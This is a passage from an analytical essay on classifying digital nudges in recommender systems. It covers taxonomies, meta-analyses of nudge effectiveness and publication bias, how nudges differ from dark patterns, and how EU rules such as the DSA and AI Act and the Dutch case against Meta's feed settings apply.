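Johnson and colleagues agree with Münscher and colleagues on decoys. They don't list decoys as a tool, but when discussing how many options to offer, they warn that adding or removing one option can influence which of the others people choose.

"Deceive" is a strange heading for decoys. In the snack experiment, Lee and colleagues put a small withered apple next to a large shiny one to draw people away from a cookie, and everyone could see that the small apple was withered. The word fits the game's useless extra time much better. Caraban and colleagues may have meant that the designer offers an option nobody is supposed to choose. That is a fair criticism of decoys, but it concerns the designer's motive rather than whether people are misled.

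Imagining each recipe on its own card, with its picture, text and labels, helps classify most of these cases. Changing what is written on a card changes decision information, while adding, removing, reordering or grouping cards changes decision structure. By this test, the top slot, the decoy and the missing recipes are all structure. A heading such as "healthy" above a group of cards is information, although the grouping itself is structure.

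The test also separates the time limit into two nudges that the schemes treat as one. Writing "only until Saturday" on a card changes information, while removing the card on Saturday changes structure. A site can do either without the other, but if it writes the date and leaves the recipe up after Saturday, the claim is false.

The cards don't help classify social cues, because the popularity badge is also text on a card. A separate social category therefore still needs its own rule.

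### Trees and facets

Jesse and Jannach classify nudges in a tree, where each nudge belongs to one subcategory and each subcategory to one category. Hansen and Jespersen use a small faceted scheme, which gives each nudge a value on several separate dimensions, much as a library catalogue records a book's subject, language and date. META BI is a much larger faceted scheme, with 20 dimensions.

Designers can browse a tree of categories and students can learn it. Its totals also add up, so a survey can report 87 mechanisms and say how many are in each category. But whoever builds the tree has to decide which feature of a nudge matters most, and everyone who uses it has to work with that decision. Jesse and Jannach classified public pledges by the promise, while Caraban and colleagues classified them by the audience, so anyone looking for research on social pressure will find pledges only in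 Caraban and colleagues' tree.

The four categories combine three questions that a faceted scheme would treat separately: whether the designer changed the information or the structure, whether the nudge involves other people, and whether it helps the user with one of their own goals.

| Element | Design change | Other people | Her own goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soup in the top slot | Order | No | No |
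| "Low fat" label | Text | No | No |
| Preselected box | Default | No | No |
| "Most cooked this week" badge | Text | Yes | No |
| Line about her goal | Text | No | Yes |
| Recipes left out | Selection | No | No |
| Pledge to friends to cook low-fat dinners | Added step | Yes | Yes |

With this record, researchers don't have to choose between calling the badge information and calling it social. They can also recover most of the older labels from it. A nudge with a "yes" in the last column is decision assistance. Of the remaining nudges, those with a "yes" under "other people" are social decision appeal, and the design change determines whether the rest are information or structure. Ignoring the "other people" column gives something close to Münscher and colleagues' three categories, in which the badge is decision information. Researchers could include studies coded this way in either kind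 of average without rereading them.

Facets also help when two design changes depend on each other. Johnson and colleagues describe research by Levav and colleagues (2010) in which people customising a product were more likely to accept the default settings if they started with the features that had the most options. A faceted record can list this result under both order and defaults, whereas a tree with one place per study has to leave one out.

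The main drawback of facets is that they leave few examples in each category. Caraban and colleagues did something like a faceted classification when they placed their 23 mechanisms in Hansen and Jespersen's four cells. That makes 92 possible combinations, and they had only 74 examples, too few to calculate an average effect for most combinations. Researchers can merge combinations by ignoring a dimension, but then they have to justify which one they ignored.

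Classifying nudges by facets can also make a guess look like a measurement. Of the 74 examples, Caraban and colleagues put 39 in the transparent and reflective cell, 19 in the transparent and automatic cell, and 16 in the non-transparent and automatic cell. That leaves the fourth cell, for hidden nudges that influence deliberate choices, empty. But they illustrate that cell with adding irrelevant alternatives to a set of options, which is how a decoy works, and their review includes two experiments with decoys. Either they put the decoys in a cell that doesn't suit them or the count is wrong.

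Evidence about users can sometimes replace a coder's guess about whether they recognise a nudge. Caraban and colleagues cite opt-out policies as nudges that people may not recognise, but they also describe a programme that gave people vaccination appointments unless they declined. Of those enrolled, 61% cancelled, so most had evidently noticed. A coder with such a figure should use it. Without one, leaving the transparency column blank would be more honest than filling it from a screenshot.

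A short faceted record is better for pooling experiments on recommenders, with the design change as a compulsory entry and perhaps two or three others. The tree is easier to use for teaching or for giving designers ideas. Twenty dimensions are probably too many for any of these purposes unless a study reports far more about its users than most do.

### One option in one sentence

A chatbot is a useful test of both kinds of scheme because it may not show a list. Suppose the user of the recipe site asks a chatbot for a quick dinner, and it answers, "Try the lentil soup, which takes 20 minutes, has less fat than your usual pasta and is this week's favourite." The chatbot has picked one recipe out of 4,000, given two facts about it, hinted at the user's goal and reported what other people cooked. Its answer falls under all four of Jesse and Jannach's categories, so a tree that allows only one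 label would leave most of it unclassified.

Existing schemes do cover offering a single option. Johnson and colleagues open their discussion of task structure by asking whether people should see one option at a time, two, or a hundred. They suggest four or five as a reasonable start, with more on request. Jesse and Jannach's decision structure category includes a mechanism called "structure of evaluation", which covers the difference between judging items one at a time and judging them all at once.

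The chatbot's soup would be a default only if the chatbot put the ingredients in the user's basket unless she objected. Here, she gets nothing if she doesn't answer the chatbot.

Facets classify this message better than a tree does, but only if the coder enters the choice of recipe and the wording separately, because the two differ in transparency. The user can see the reasons for the soup and think about them, so the wording is reflective and fairly transparent. She can't see the 3,999 recipes the chatbot passed over, or why, so the selection is not transparent.

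Separating the choice of recipe from its description is harder in an experiment. A researcher can change the sentence that describes a recommended soup, but replacing the soup with a creamier pasta would make "has less fat than your usual pasta" false. What a chatbot can truthfully say depends on the recipe it has picked. Its choice may also depend on what it can say, if the language model tends to pick recipes that are easy to praise.

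In the hotel and coffee experiments by Halimeh and colleagues, a recommender first chose items to match participants' stated preferences, and a language model then wrote the explanations. This order let the researchers vary the wording alone. One control group saw explanations that mentioned only their preferences, and another saw the sustainability facts stated plainly. Comparing these two groups isolates the effect of including the facts, and comparing the plain version with the framed one isolates the effect of the wording. The experiments didn't study a chatbot that offers one option, but participants stated their preferences directly, as users of conversational recommenders do.

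A similar experiment on a chatbot would need a second part to test the effect of the selection. The researchers could fix a bare template, such as "Try this recipe, which takes [number] minutes", and vary the recipe. Most of the difference in what people cook would then come from the selection, though a small part could come from the number of minutes unless the recipes take equally long.

Both parts require a system that picks first and writes afterwards. If one model does both in a single step, the finished sentence contains no record of the alternatives. Developers could solve this by making the system save a shortlist before it writes, which would also give coders alternatives to compare the soup with. The system would need to save the user's request too, since Malthouse and colleagues found that the way a request describes the buyer can affect whether a brand appears.

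Asking users whether they liked the chatbot's answer would not show whether it changed what they cook. In Halimeh and colleagues' studies, plain sustainability facts barely changed participants' choices but still improved their ratings of the explanations. A chatbot could also change what people cook without changing how they rate it.

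## Do the categories predict how well a nudge works?

A classification would be more useful if it also helped designers predict which nudges will change behaviour most. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues tested this in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2021) with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They sorted experiments into Münscher and colleagues' three categories and concluded that decision-structure nudges work best. Other researchers have since reanalysed the same data and disagree about whether the average nudge has any effect.

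### The averages and the spread

Mertens and colleagues looked for randomised experiments that measured individuals' real or hypothetical choices. They left out experiments that combined several techniques, so they could assign each result to a single technique. The first version of the paper had 455 effects from 214 publications. According to erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging? #3*, they later updated about 50 effects and removed a few from a retracted study. The corrected data contain 447 effects from 212 publications, with an average effect of d = .43 (95% confidence interval .38 to .48).

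Cohen's d puts results in different units on a common scale:

d = (average with the nudge − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ. Suppose users of the recipe site choose dinners with 20 grams of fat on average, with a standard deviation of 10 grams, and a nudge lowers the average to 15.7 grams. The difference of 4.3 grams is .43 standard deviations, so d is .43, counting a change in the desired direction as positive. If the amounts follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the nudged users choose less fat than the average user without the nudge.

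Dividing by the standard deviation can also produce odd results. The largest effect in the collection, d = 3.08, comes from a university cafeteria that served 50% more pasta on some days. Replication Index's September 2026 reanalysis, *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, explains that the figure is so high because everybody who finished the pasta had the same score, which made the standard deviation tiny. For calories in the whole meal, d was about .80.

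Decision structure had the highest average effect of the three categories, at .58 (.50 to .66), followed by decision information at .25 (.19 to .30) and decision assistance at .22 (.15 to .29). These figures come from *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), which analysed each category of the corrected data separately. Mertens and colleagues estimated all three in one model on the original data and found a smaller gap, with averages ranging from .31 to .55.

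The confidence intervals are narrow because they describe averages, and the effects of individual nudges vary much more. Using the original data, Mertens and colleagues estimated that 95% of nudges have effects between −.48 and 1.39, and that about 15% backfire.

This spread limits how well a category can predict a nudge's effect. The average effect of structure nudges is .33 larger than that of information nudges, but the standard deviation of effects across the whole collection is about .48. If effects vary that much within each category, a randomly chosen structure nudge will be stronger than a randomly chosen information nudge about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

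The subject of the choice may predict how well a nudge works just as well as the nudge's category does. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) lists average effects of .65 for nudges about food and .24 for nudges about finance. That gap is wider than the one between structure nudges and information nudges.

### How publication bias inflates an average

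Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a result that shows an effect. In this invented example, a nudge has a true effect of d = .10, and 100 teams test it independently, each with 50 people in the nudged group and 50 in the control group.

1. With groups this small, chance typically moves a team's result up or down by about .20. A few teams find effects near .50, and others find negative ones.
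2. A positive result is statistically significant only if d is above about .39. About seven of the 100 teams get one.
3. If only those seven publish, the published average is .48, nearly five times the true effect.
4. If a fifth of the other teams publish too, the average is .19, which is still almost double.

Large studies have this problem much less. With 5,000 people in each group, nearly every team would get a significant result close to .10 and could publish it. A literature with publication bias therefore tends to have larger effects in its smaller studies.

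Mertens and colleagues found this pattern using Egger's test, a standard method, and called the bias moderate. On the corrected data, they estimated that the true average would be .31 if the bias was moderate and .08 if it was severe, but they based their main conclusions on the unadjusted average. The pattern can also arise without bias, since researchers who expect a large effect may reasonably recruit fewer people.

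### What remains after correction?

Maier and colleagues used robust Bayesian meta-analysis to avoid choosing between "moderate" and "severe". This method averages over many statistical models and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. Some of the models estimate how much less often unsuccessful results get published. Others use the relationship between precision and effect size to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

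The method could not fully handle studies that reported several results. The researchers therefore ran it twice, first on all results as if they were independent and then on only the most precise result from each study. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| | Uncorrected average | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
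| All nudges | .43 | .04 (.00 to .14) | .11 (.00 to .24) |
| Decision information | .25 | .00 (.00 to .00) | .00 (.00 to .07) |
| Decision structure | .58 | .12 (.00 to .43) | .23 (.00 to .49) |
| Decision assistance | .22 | .01 (.00 to .07) | .01 (.00 to .12) |

Structure nudges still rank first, but their interval now includes zero. The paper also reports Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an average effect of zero and a nonzero one. With all results included, zero fits better by 34 to 1 for information nudges and 9 to 1 for assistance nudges, while the two fit about equally well for structure nudges. With only the most precise results, a nonzero average fits better by about 3 to 1, both for structure nudges and for all nudges together.

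"No evidence for nudging" is therefore too strong a title for these results. Maier and colleagues more or less agreed in their *Rejoinder* on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, writing that they would now add the word "overall". They also estimated that 21.5% of the effects in this literature are larger than .30 after correction, so some nudges may work well.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages of −.01, .07 and .08. They were more concerned about how much the effects vary. If the bias is severe, 95% of effects fall within about 1.00 of an average of .08, so a nudge could have a large effect in either direction or none. They see no reason to expect large and consistent effects, with a few exceptions such as defaults, and want researchers to study when and where nudges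 work instead of averaging their effects.

Mertens and colleagues replied to their critics and, according to erikgahner.dk, confirmed that publication bias is a problem in this literature. The size of the problem is still disputed.

### The missing negative results

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret a gap in the data. Bakdash and Marusich plotted the effects and found that the values stop abruptly at zero or just below it in four of the six subject areas. They think people probably suppressed unfavourable results. They also found that about 63% of the effects are below the overall average, because a few very large effects pull it up.

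Another explanation, from Replication Index, is that few nudges backfire. The corrections by Maier and colleagues and Szaszi and colleagues include models that assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must have negative effects. But 91% of the published effects are positive, so the models attribute the difference to unpublished failures. The data would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any did harm. The published results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

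This is a good objection to treating the near-zero average as settled, but the replacement figure is less convincing. Replication Index analysed only the positive results and estimated their average true effect at .37 (.14 to .60). Averaging only positive results gives a positive figure even when the average across all results is zero. For example, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of .30, averages .24. A designer doesn't know in advance whether a new nudge will have a positive effect, so .37 is too optimistic as a forecast unless harmful nudges are rare.

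*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes better evidence from trials that researchers could not easily hide or adjust. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of 126 trials by government nudge units, covering 23 million people. These nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the difference to selective publication and small samples.

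Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data, also makes results harder to adjust. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, cite a meta-analysis of preregistered nudge experiments that found an average effect of d = .23. Together, these two sources suggest that the average nudge has a small positive effect, well below .43.

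### What goes into a category average?

Even an unbiased average is of little use if it combines experiments that have little in common. In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) looked up the reminder studies with the smallest and largest effects. The average effect for reminders was .29.

The smallest effect came from Danish students who could choose a vegetarian dish. When the canteen labelled it "dish of the day", 4 of 37 students chose it, compared with 7 of 47 without the label. The researchers did not randomly assign individual students to the two conditions. The largest effect, d = 1.18, came from text messages reminding teenagers to go to bed. That figure covers only the 20 non-Hispanic white teenagers, and the messages had no significant effect on the full sample of 46. Mertens and colleagues asked for the other teenagers' results but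 received no reply.

The averages also depend on how studies are classified. The "dish of the day" label was counted as a reminder, which is a type of decision assistance, but in Jesse and Jannach's version of the classification it would fit better under increased salience, which is a type of decision information. Recoding such studies would change the averages for both categories.

The sign of an effect size can also be arbitrary. The most negative food result, d = −.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The researchers had correctly predicted that this would discourage people from choosing those dishes, but the meta-analysis counted the result as a nudge that backfired.

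Joe and colleagues conclude that nobody should forecast a reminder's effect from the average effect of reminders. They would instead consider what the reminder says, who receives it and what it is meant to change. A post on Bayesian Spectacles uses the bedtime study to defend the average. The study's result came from 20 people and is probably too high, partly by luck, so a sensible forecast should be closer to the average for similar nudges. Using the corrected average for decision assistance, the post lowers the estimated effect from 1.18 to .07.

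Some reduction is clearly right for such a small study, but how large it should be depends on how similar the other nudges in the category are. Studies of labels on canteen dishes are weak evidence about text messages at bedtime. A narrower group, such as text reminders about health, would be a better guide if it had enough studies.

### Is it structure or defaults?

Defaults, the best-known structure nudge, had the highest average effect of the nine techniques, at .62 in the original data. They could account for much of the category's lead. Mertens and colleagues think this is unlikely because the techniques within each category did not differ significantly. That is weak evidence that the techniques are equally effective, since real differences are hard to detect when effects vary so much. The averages for individual techniques were also not corrected for publication bias.

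Other reviews give mixed evidence. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a review of 78 nudges for reducing meat consumption in places that serve food. The twelve defaults worked well, but the review did not find any other type effective. However, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an earlier meta-analysis on healthy eating in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics. Easier access changes the effort involved, so it counts as decision structure even though it is not a default.

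*A Meta-Analysis Assessing the Effectiveness of Demand-Side Interventions for Sustainable Food Consumption*, by Paul Lohmann and colleagues, is the largest recent review of food choices. It pooled 306 effects from 110 articles on what people ate, bought or threw away. Busch (2026), in *Small on average*, reports that structure interventions had the largest effects and still changed behaviour after correction for publication bias, while the effects of many other types moved closer to zero. This is good support for the ranking. But Lohmann's structure category includes defaults, greater availability and smaller portions, so we can't tell from its average how much each contributes.

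It is doubtful that portion size even belongs in the category. Barbara Rolls, whose laboratory ran the pasta study, told Joe and colleagues that the study involved no nudge, because customers could not choose their portion size.

A similar problem affects *Nudging to increase the uptake of cancer screening*, a review that uses the same three categories. It finds that combining structure changes with reminders and information may increase uptake more than information alone. One of its most successful examples is a Japanese trial of hepatitis screening that included a full subsidy. People who received only a reminder had to pay 612 yen. Removing a fee changes the price, so it is at most a micro-incentive and is not evidence that rearranging a list works.

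Even defaults are too unreliable to use without testing. In their 2025 review, Szaszi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 17% of default studies found no effect and 3.5% found a negative one. When researchers ran the same default experiment on 11 groups of participants, the effect ranged from about .2 to .9. In a colonoscopy study, attendance was lower among people who were sent a prescheduled appointment than among people who could schedule their own.

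Recommender systems change decision structure mainly by selecting and ordering items, and only sometimes by preselecting one. If defaults produce most of the decision-structure category's advantage, that advantage is weak evidence that moving an item to the top of the page works well. Designers would need an average effect for list position, ideally from pages where people have to scroll.

Mertens and colleagues also report no separate average for social decision appeal, because they used the three-category version. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* partly fills this gap for health behaviour. In that literature too, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so an uncorrected average would probably be too high.

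### Eight successes in eleven recommender studies

There is much less evidence from recommenders. Jesse and Jannach found 11 studies that measured whether nudges changed users' behaviour, and eight reported that at least one mechanism had an effect. They call this encouraging but note that some samples were very small. Leaving out two outliers, the median study in their survey had 100 participants.

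Counting successes is a poor way to judge effectiveness, because it treats a tiny effect the same as a large one. A study that tests several mechanisms also has several chances to succeed. If five nudges do nothing and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 23%.

The number of successes is also suspiciously high for studies of this size. With 100 people in two equal groups, a study has about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of d = .20 and a 57% chance of detecting one of d = .43. Eleven such studies should produce about two successes if the effect is .20 and six if it is .43. Nudges may work unusually well in recommenders, but multiple tests and unpublished failures could also explain the eight successes.

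The eight also include weak tests of a nudge, such as the recipe-picture study, which had no control group. The snack experiment counts as a failure even though its default worked. Stricter rules would change the tally but still not give an effect size.

These studies also cannot show whether structure works better than information in a recommender. In the wireless-network study, colour (information) had more effect than order (structure), the reverse of the ranking in the meta-analysis. One app is not enough to overturn that ranking, but it is a good reason not to assume that the ranking applies to lists on a screen. A fairer test would randomly assign users of the same recommendation page to a label, a default or a change of position.

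Such a test would also have to run for longer than a month or two. Only two studies in the survey looked beyond immediate effects, and that is how long they lasted. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) argues from research outside recommenders that when a behaviour takes sustained self-control, the effects of information and of changes to the choice environment tend to fade once the intervention ends. A user trying to eat less fat may need that self-control every evening.

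The outcomes researchers measured were also narrow. Jesse and Jannach's summary of the 11 studies mentions users' satisfaction in one case and the perceived usefulness of the nudge in another, but no study that asked users whether they felt manipulated.

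## Can the classification tell helpful nudges from manipulation?

The four categories mostly describe the form of a nudge and leave out its purpose. Suppose an employer's website has a pre-ticked box that reads "put 3% of my pay into the pension plan", and the recipe site has one that reads "continue with Premium at €8 a month after the free trial". Both boxes enrol people who do nothing, so a coder would correctly file both under automatic enrolment, in decision structure. But the first probably leaves most employees better off, while much of the money from the second comes from people who forgot about the subscription.

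Unlike the other categories, decision assistance partly separates helpful nudges from manipulation, because its definition mentions the user's own intentions. The reminder "You wanted to eat less fat" fits this definition. "You still haven't tried Premium" has the same form and could appear in the same place, but it serves the site's goal. A researcher who applies the definition strictly can't classify the Premium reminder as decision assistance, and no other category has a subcategory for reminders.

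### Deceit in the catalogue

The decision information category in Jesse and Jannach's catalogue includes "using visuals to deceit", hiding things and making resources scarce, along with warnings and simplified explanations. They say that ethics is not their main concern, and that others have advised designers to consider the implications of unethical nudges. They also note that a common definition of persuasive technology rules out deception. Their catalogue draws partly on that field but still includes a deceptive method.

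A neutral list lets researchers use experiments on both pensions and subscriptions to study how strongly a pre-ticked box affects people. It also gives regulators the names they need for harmful designs. If the list left out bad uses, coders would first have to agree on which uses were bad, and they already often disagree about plain design changes.

The argument against listing deceptive designs as nudges is that "nudge" suggests approval, because Thaler and Sunstein tied the word to helping people. Designers also look through these lists for ideas. Jesse and Jannach describe the mechanisms that nobody has tried in recommenders as a "huge potential", even though their catalogue includes deceit. A company that copied a misleading design from it could say that it was only nudging.

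This objection is stronger against the name than against the list. The same entries would imply much less approval under the title "ways to influence choices". The entry on deceit also needs rewriting, whatever the title, because it names a judgement instead of a design. A coder could check "make a portion look larger than it is". That wording would also leave open whether the trick does harm, which is sensible because some visual tricks help the people they fool, such as road stripes that get drivers to slow down.

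### Four questions to add

To judge a case, a coder needs to know whose interest the design serves, whether the user can notice it, how easily she can refuse, and whether it gives her a false belief. The examples below are invented.

| Design | Category | Who gains? | Can she notice it? | Can she refuse easily? | Does it mislead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticked pension box, with a letter explaining it | Structure | Mostly the employee | Yes | Yes, with one form | No |
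| Ticked Premium box, with cancellation only by phone | Structure | Mostly the site | If she reads the small print | No | Perhaps, if "free" is all she sees |
| "Only 2 soup kits left", which is true | Information | Possibly both | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Only 2 soup kits left", which is false | Information | The site | She sees the message but not that it is false | Yes | Yes |
| Soup in the top slot because a brand paid | Structure | The site and the brand | No | Yes, by scrolling | Yes, if she thinks the order reflects her taste |
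| Reminder of her own goal | Assistance | The user | Yes | Yes | No |

The two soup-kit messages are identical on the screen, so a coder would need the site's stock records to tell them apart. The answers shouldn't simply be added up into a score. In the paid slot example, a user can easily scroll past the soup, but she has no reason to if she believes that the site chose it for her.

The first question is usually the hardest because users differ. In Germany, a basic supplier provides a household's electricity until the household signs another contract. Lemken (2021) points out in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* that a greener default contract might improve welfare overall but leave some households with a more expensive contract that doesn't reflect their views. A coder could record who gains on average, and who loses.

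### What a closer look at defaults adds

Lemken reviewed 61 studies of defaults and described defaults by six characteristics:

- the initial state of the choice
- how invasive the default is
- the psychological effect it relies on
- how visible the decision is
- whether the designer customises the default or uses one for everybody
- whether the designer discloses the intent.

The initial state can be a default that the designer opposes, an active choice with all options presented equally, or a default that the designer wants. In studies that tested all three, moving from an active choice to the wanted default tended to change behaviour more than moving from the opposed default to an active choice. Lemken argues that making people choose can reduce the losses of welfare and autonomy that a bad default causes.

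For the Premium trial, an active choice would mean two equal buttons, "continue for €8 a month" and "stop after the trial". The site would lose the customers who stay only because they forgot to cancel. That loss is a good reason for a regulator to require the buttons, and it makes the site unlikely to add them voluntarily.

"Default" and "active choice" versions of a request can differ in more than one way, as they did in a reviewed study that asked tourists in Indonesia to donate to conservation. The active-choice version left the amount blank, while both default versions suggested a typical donation of 10,000. One default version asked tourists whether they agreed to give that amount, and the other asked whether they did not agree. The suggested amount seems to have mattered more than the wording, so comparing the default versions with the blank space partly tested the effect of suggesting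 a number.

Lemken uses "desirable" to mean desirable to the designer, so the ticked Premium box counts as a desirable default. The six characteristics leave out the behaviour that the default promotes, on the grounds that designers often can't change the goal. Even a scheme made for ethical assessment therefore needs an extra entry for whose interest the default serves.

Lemken finds that transparent defaults work about as well as non-transparent ones. If so, designers can't easily argue that they must keep a default's purpose secret for it to work. But disclosure may also be weak protection. If people keep the Premium box just as often after reading "we ticked this because most of our income comes from it", the notice may not have helped those who didn't want Premium. Or people may have read the notice and been happy to stay. We can't tell from an equal effect which happened.

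Asking the public to approve a default doesn't fully settle whether it is helpful or manipulative either. Lemken cites studies in which a default's effect outlasted the default, and infers that defaults can shape people's preferences. People who have lived with a default for years may approve of it partly because of that experience.

### How do people see defaults and scarcity messages?

Lemken's review excluded studies that measured only what people thought of defaults, so its 61 studies are mostly evidence about behaviour. It does mention that observers consider donors less intrinsically motivated if a default influenced the donation, and that people see organ donation as more altruistic in countries where donors have to sign up than in countries where people are donors unless they opt out. A default can therefore reduce the credit people get for a choice they would have made anyway.

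Scarcity messages seem to annoy many people. Simon Shaw's *Consumers Are Becoming Wise to Your Nudge* (2019) reports a survey of about 2,000 British adults who were shown examples of the scarcity and popularity messages used by hotel booking sites. About two-thirds saw them as sales pressure, and half said they would probably distrust the company. Only one in six believed the claims.

People may respond to a survey about an imagined booking differently from how they act when they need a room, so these figures don't show that the messages fail to sell rooms. They still illustrate why a test that records only clicks can miss a negative effect. A true "only 2 left" may also fail to inform customers who have learned from other sites to disbelieve such messages.

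### Two ways to classify dark patterns

Researchers who study dark patterns start from the harmful cases. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?*, ask whether a design changes the set of choices or manipulates the flow of information. They divide these two groups into six attributes:

| How the design works | Attribute | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes the set of choices | Asymmetric | One option is harder to choose than another |
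| | Restrictive | Some options are missing |
| | Covert | The user can't see how the design influences her |
| | Disparate treatment | Some users get worse treatment than others |
| Manipulates the flow of information | Deceptive | The user comes to believe something false |
| | Hides information | Necessary information is obscured or comes late |

At the top level, this is close to the division between decision structure and decision information. The attributes add most of what the four categories lack. A pre-ticked box changes the decision structure whatever its effect, but it is asymmetric only when unticking it takes more work than leaving it ticked. The "covert" attribute describes whether users can notice the influence, and the two information attributes describe whether it misleads them. None of the six attributes directly records who gains, although Mathur and colleagues separately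 discuss harm to individuals and to society as reasons to object to a design.

This scheme has no group for popularity cues and reminders. A "most cooked this week" badge is deceptive if it is false, but has none of the six attributes if it is true. Leaving them out is reasonable for a list of harmful designs, but the scheme therefore can't replace the four categories in a study of ordinary recommenders.

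*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) combines ten existing lists from researchers and regulators into an ontology, an organised vocabulary with agreed definitions. It has 64 types of dark pattern on three levels, with five broad strategies at the top. The recipe-site examples and the matches with the four categories below are illustrations.

| Strategy | Example on the recipe site | Closest of the four categories | What doesn't fit |
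| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking | The site adds a €3 spice mix to the basket without asking | Decision structure (default) | The concealment |
| Obstruction | Joining takes one screen and cancelling takes six | Decision structure (effort) | The refusal may be too hard for a nudge |
| Interface interference | A bright "yes" button above a pale grey "no" | Decision information (salience) | Bad defaults also belong to this strategy, but are structure |
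| Forced action | The user must upload her contacts to see a recipe | None | She has no free choice |
| Social engineering | "Anna from Leeds has just joined Premium", when nobody has | Social decision appeal | The falsehood |

Forced action is the clearest mismatch, because a site that demands the user's contacts before showing her anything isn't nudging her. Gray and colleagues also put nagging, or repeated interruptions with the same request, under forced action. The message "You still haven't tried Premium" fits none of the four categories, but it counts as nagging if it keeps appearing.

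The classifications also differ on scarcity. Gray and colleagues put low-stock messages and countdown timers under social engineering, while Jesse and Jannach put scarcity under decision information. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 dark patterns. Messages about scarcity or urgency made up 1,160 of these, or 64%, so whichever category included them would appear to contain the most manipulation. The team did not show that all these messages were false, but it found timers that ran out while the offer stayed open, which an observer can discover only by returning to the page later.

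### What does European law ask?

European law has no category for nudges. Its rules depend on what a design does to people's decisions, on who runs the service, and sometimes on how much harm results. The main rules for recommenders are in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it prohibits or requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
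| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions |
| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms with recommenders | An explanation of the main ranking criteria and, if there are several ranking options, an easy way to switch |
| DSA, Article 38 | The largest platforms and search engines | At least one recommender option that is not based on profiling |
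| AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and users of AI systems | No subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and no exploiting of certain vulnerabilities, if this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |

Profiling here means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The "largest" services are those the European Commission has designated because about a tenth of the EU's population visits them each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of search engines in August 2026. Article 38 can therefore apply to chatbot recommendations as well as to lists and feeds.

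The harm condition makes Article 5 of the AI Act much narrower than the DSA's rule on interfaces. Suppose an AI system on the recipe site learned when a user was tired and then described an overpriced soup in misleading terms. That would be manipulative by most standards, but losing a few euros would hardly count as significant harm. Using the same method to sell a large loan to someone in financial trouble might well meet the condition.

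The DSA puts fewer limits on what a recommender shows. Articles 27 and 38 give users an explanation of the ranking and an alternative to it, but don't require the operator to rank healthy recipes first or to act in the user's interest. A site could rank by profit and still comply, as long as it disclosed this. That leaves users to judge the ranking, so the way a platform presents the alternative matters.

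The European Data Protection Board brings together national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), in the version adopted on 17 September, tell platforms to present recommender options equally and not to nudge users towards the one based on profiling. While the option without profiling is active, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile the user. A bright button for the feed based on profiling and a grey link for the other feed would break the rule on equal presentation, even if both worked.

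### A feed that kept coming back

A Dutch case against Meta shows how courts can apply these rules to design changes that look minor on a screen. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued over the settings for Facebook's and Instagram's feeds, and the District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October 2025. As the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports, the court found two separate breaches:

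1. **Access.** The setting for a feed without profiling was not directly and easily accessible in several parts of the apps, which broke Article 27.
2. **Persistence.** Meta did not keep the user's choice of that feed, so she had to select it again. The court called this a dark pattern under Article 25.

In Jesse and Jannach's terms, the first is a change in effort and the second a change in defaults, so both belong to decision structure, as does the ticked pension box. The main difference is that the Facebook user had already refused the personalised feed, but Facebook brought it back when she moved around the app or reopened it. Researchers who record how easily people can refuse a nudge should therefore also record whether the refusal lasts.

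The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on 10 March 2026. It also raised the maximum penalty for not complying from €5 million to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*. Meta had already changed its interface for Dutch users in January, as the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes.

The changes were hard to check. Bits of Freedom reports in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026) that Meta introduced them in stages, and that at least 4% of users still had the old interface two months after many others had received the new one. Meta also showed different versions to different groups to test which worked best. The campaigners sometimes couldn't tell whether an unexpected screen was a test, a bug or a breach of the order. They concluded that Meta now seemed to comply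 with all the orders, but they still disputed whether it had done so on time. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch supreme court.

This account comes from the winning side. The case is also unusual because a private group brought it, and Peers notes that it is still unclear from EU case law whether people can enforce the DSA in court alongside regulators. The supreme court's decision could therefore affect more than Meta's feed settings.

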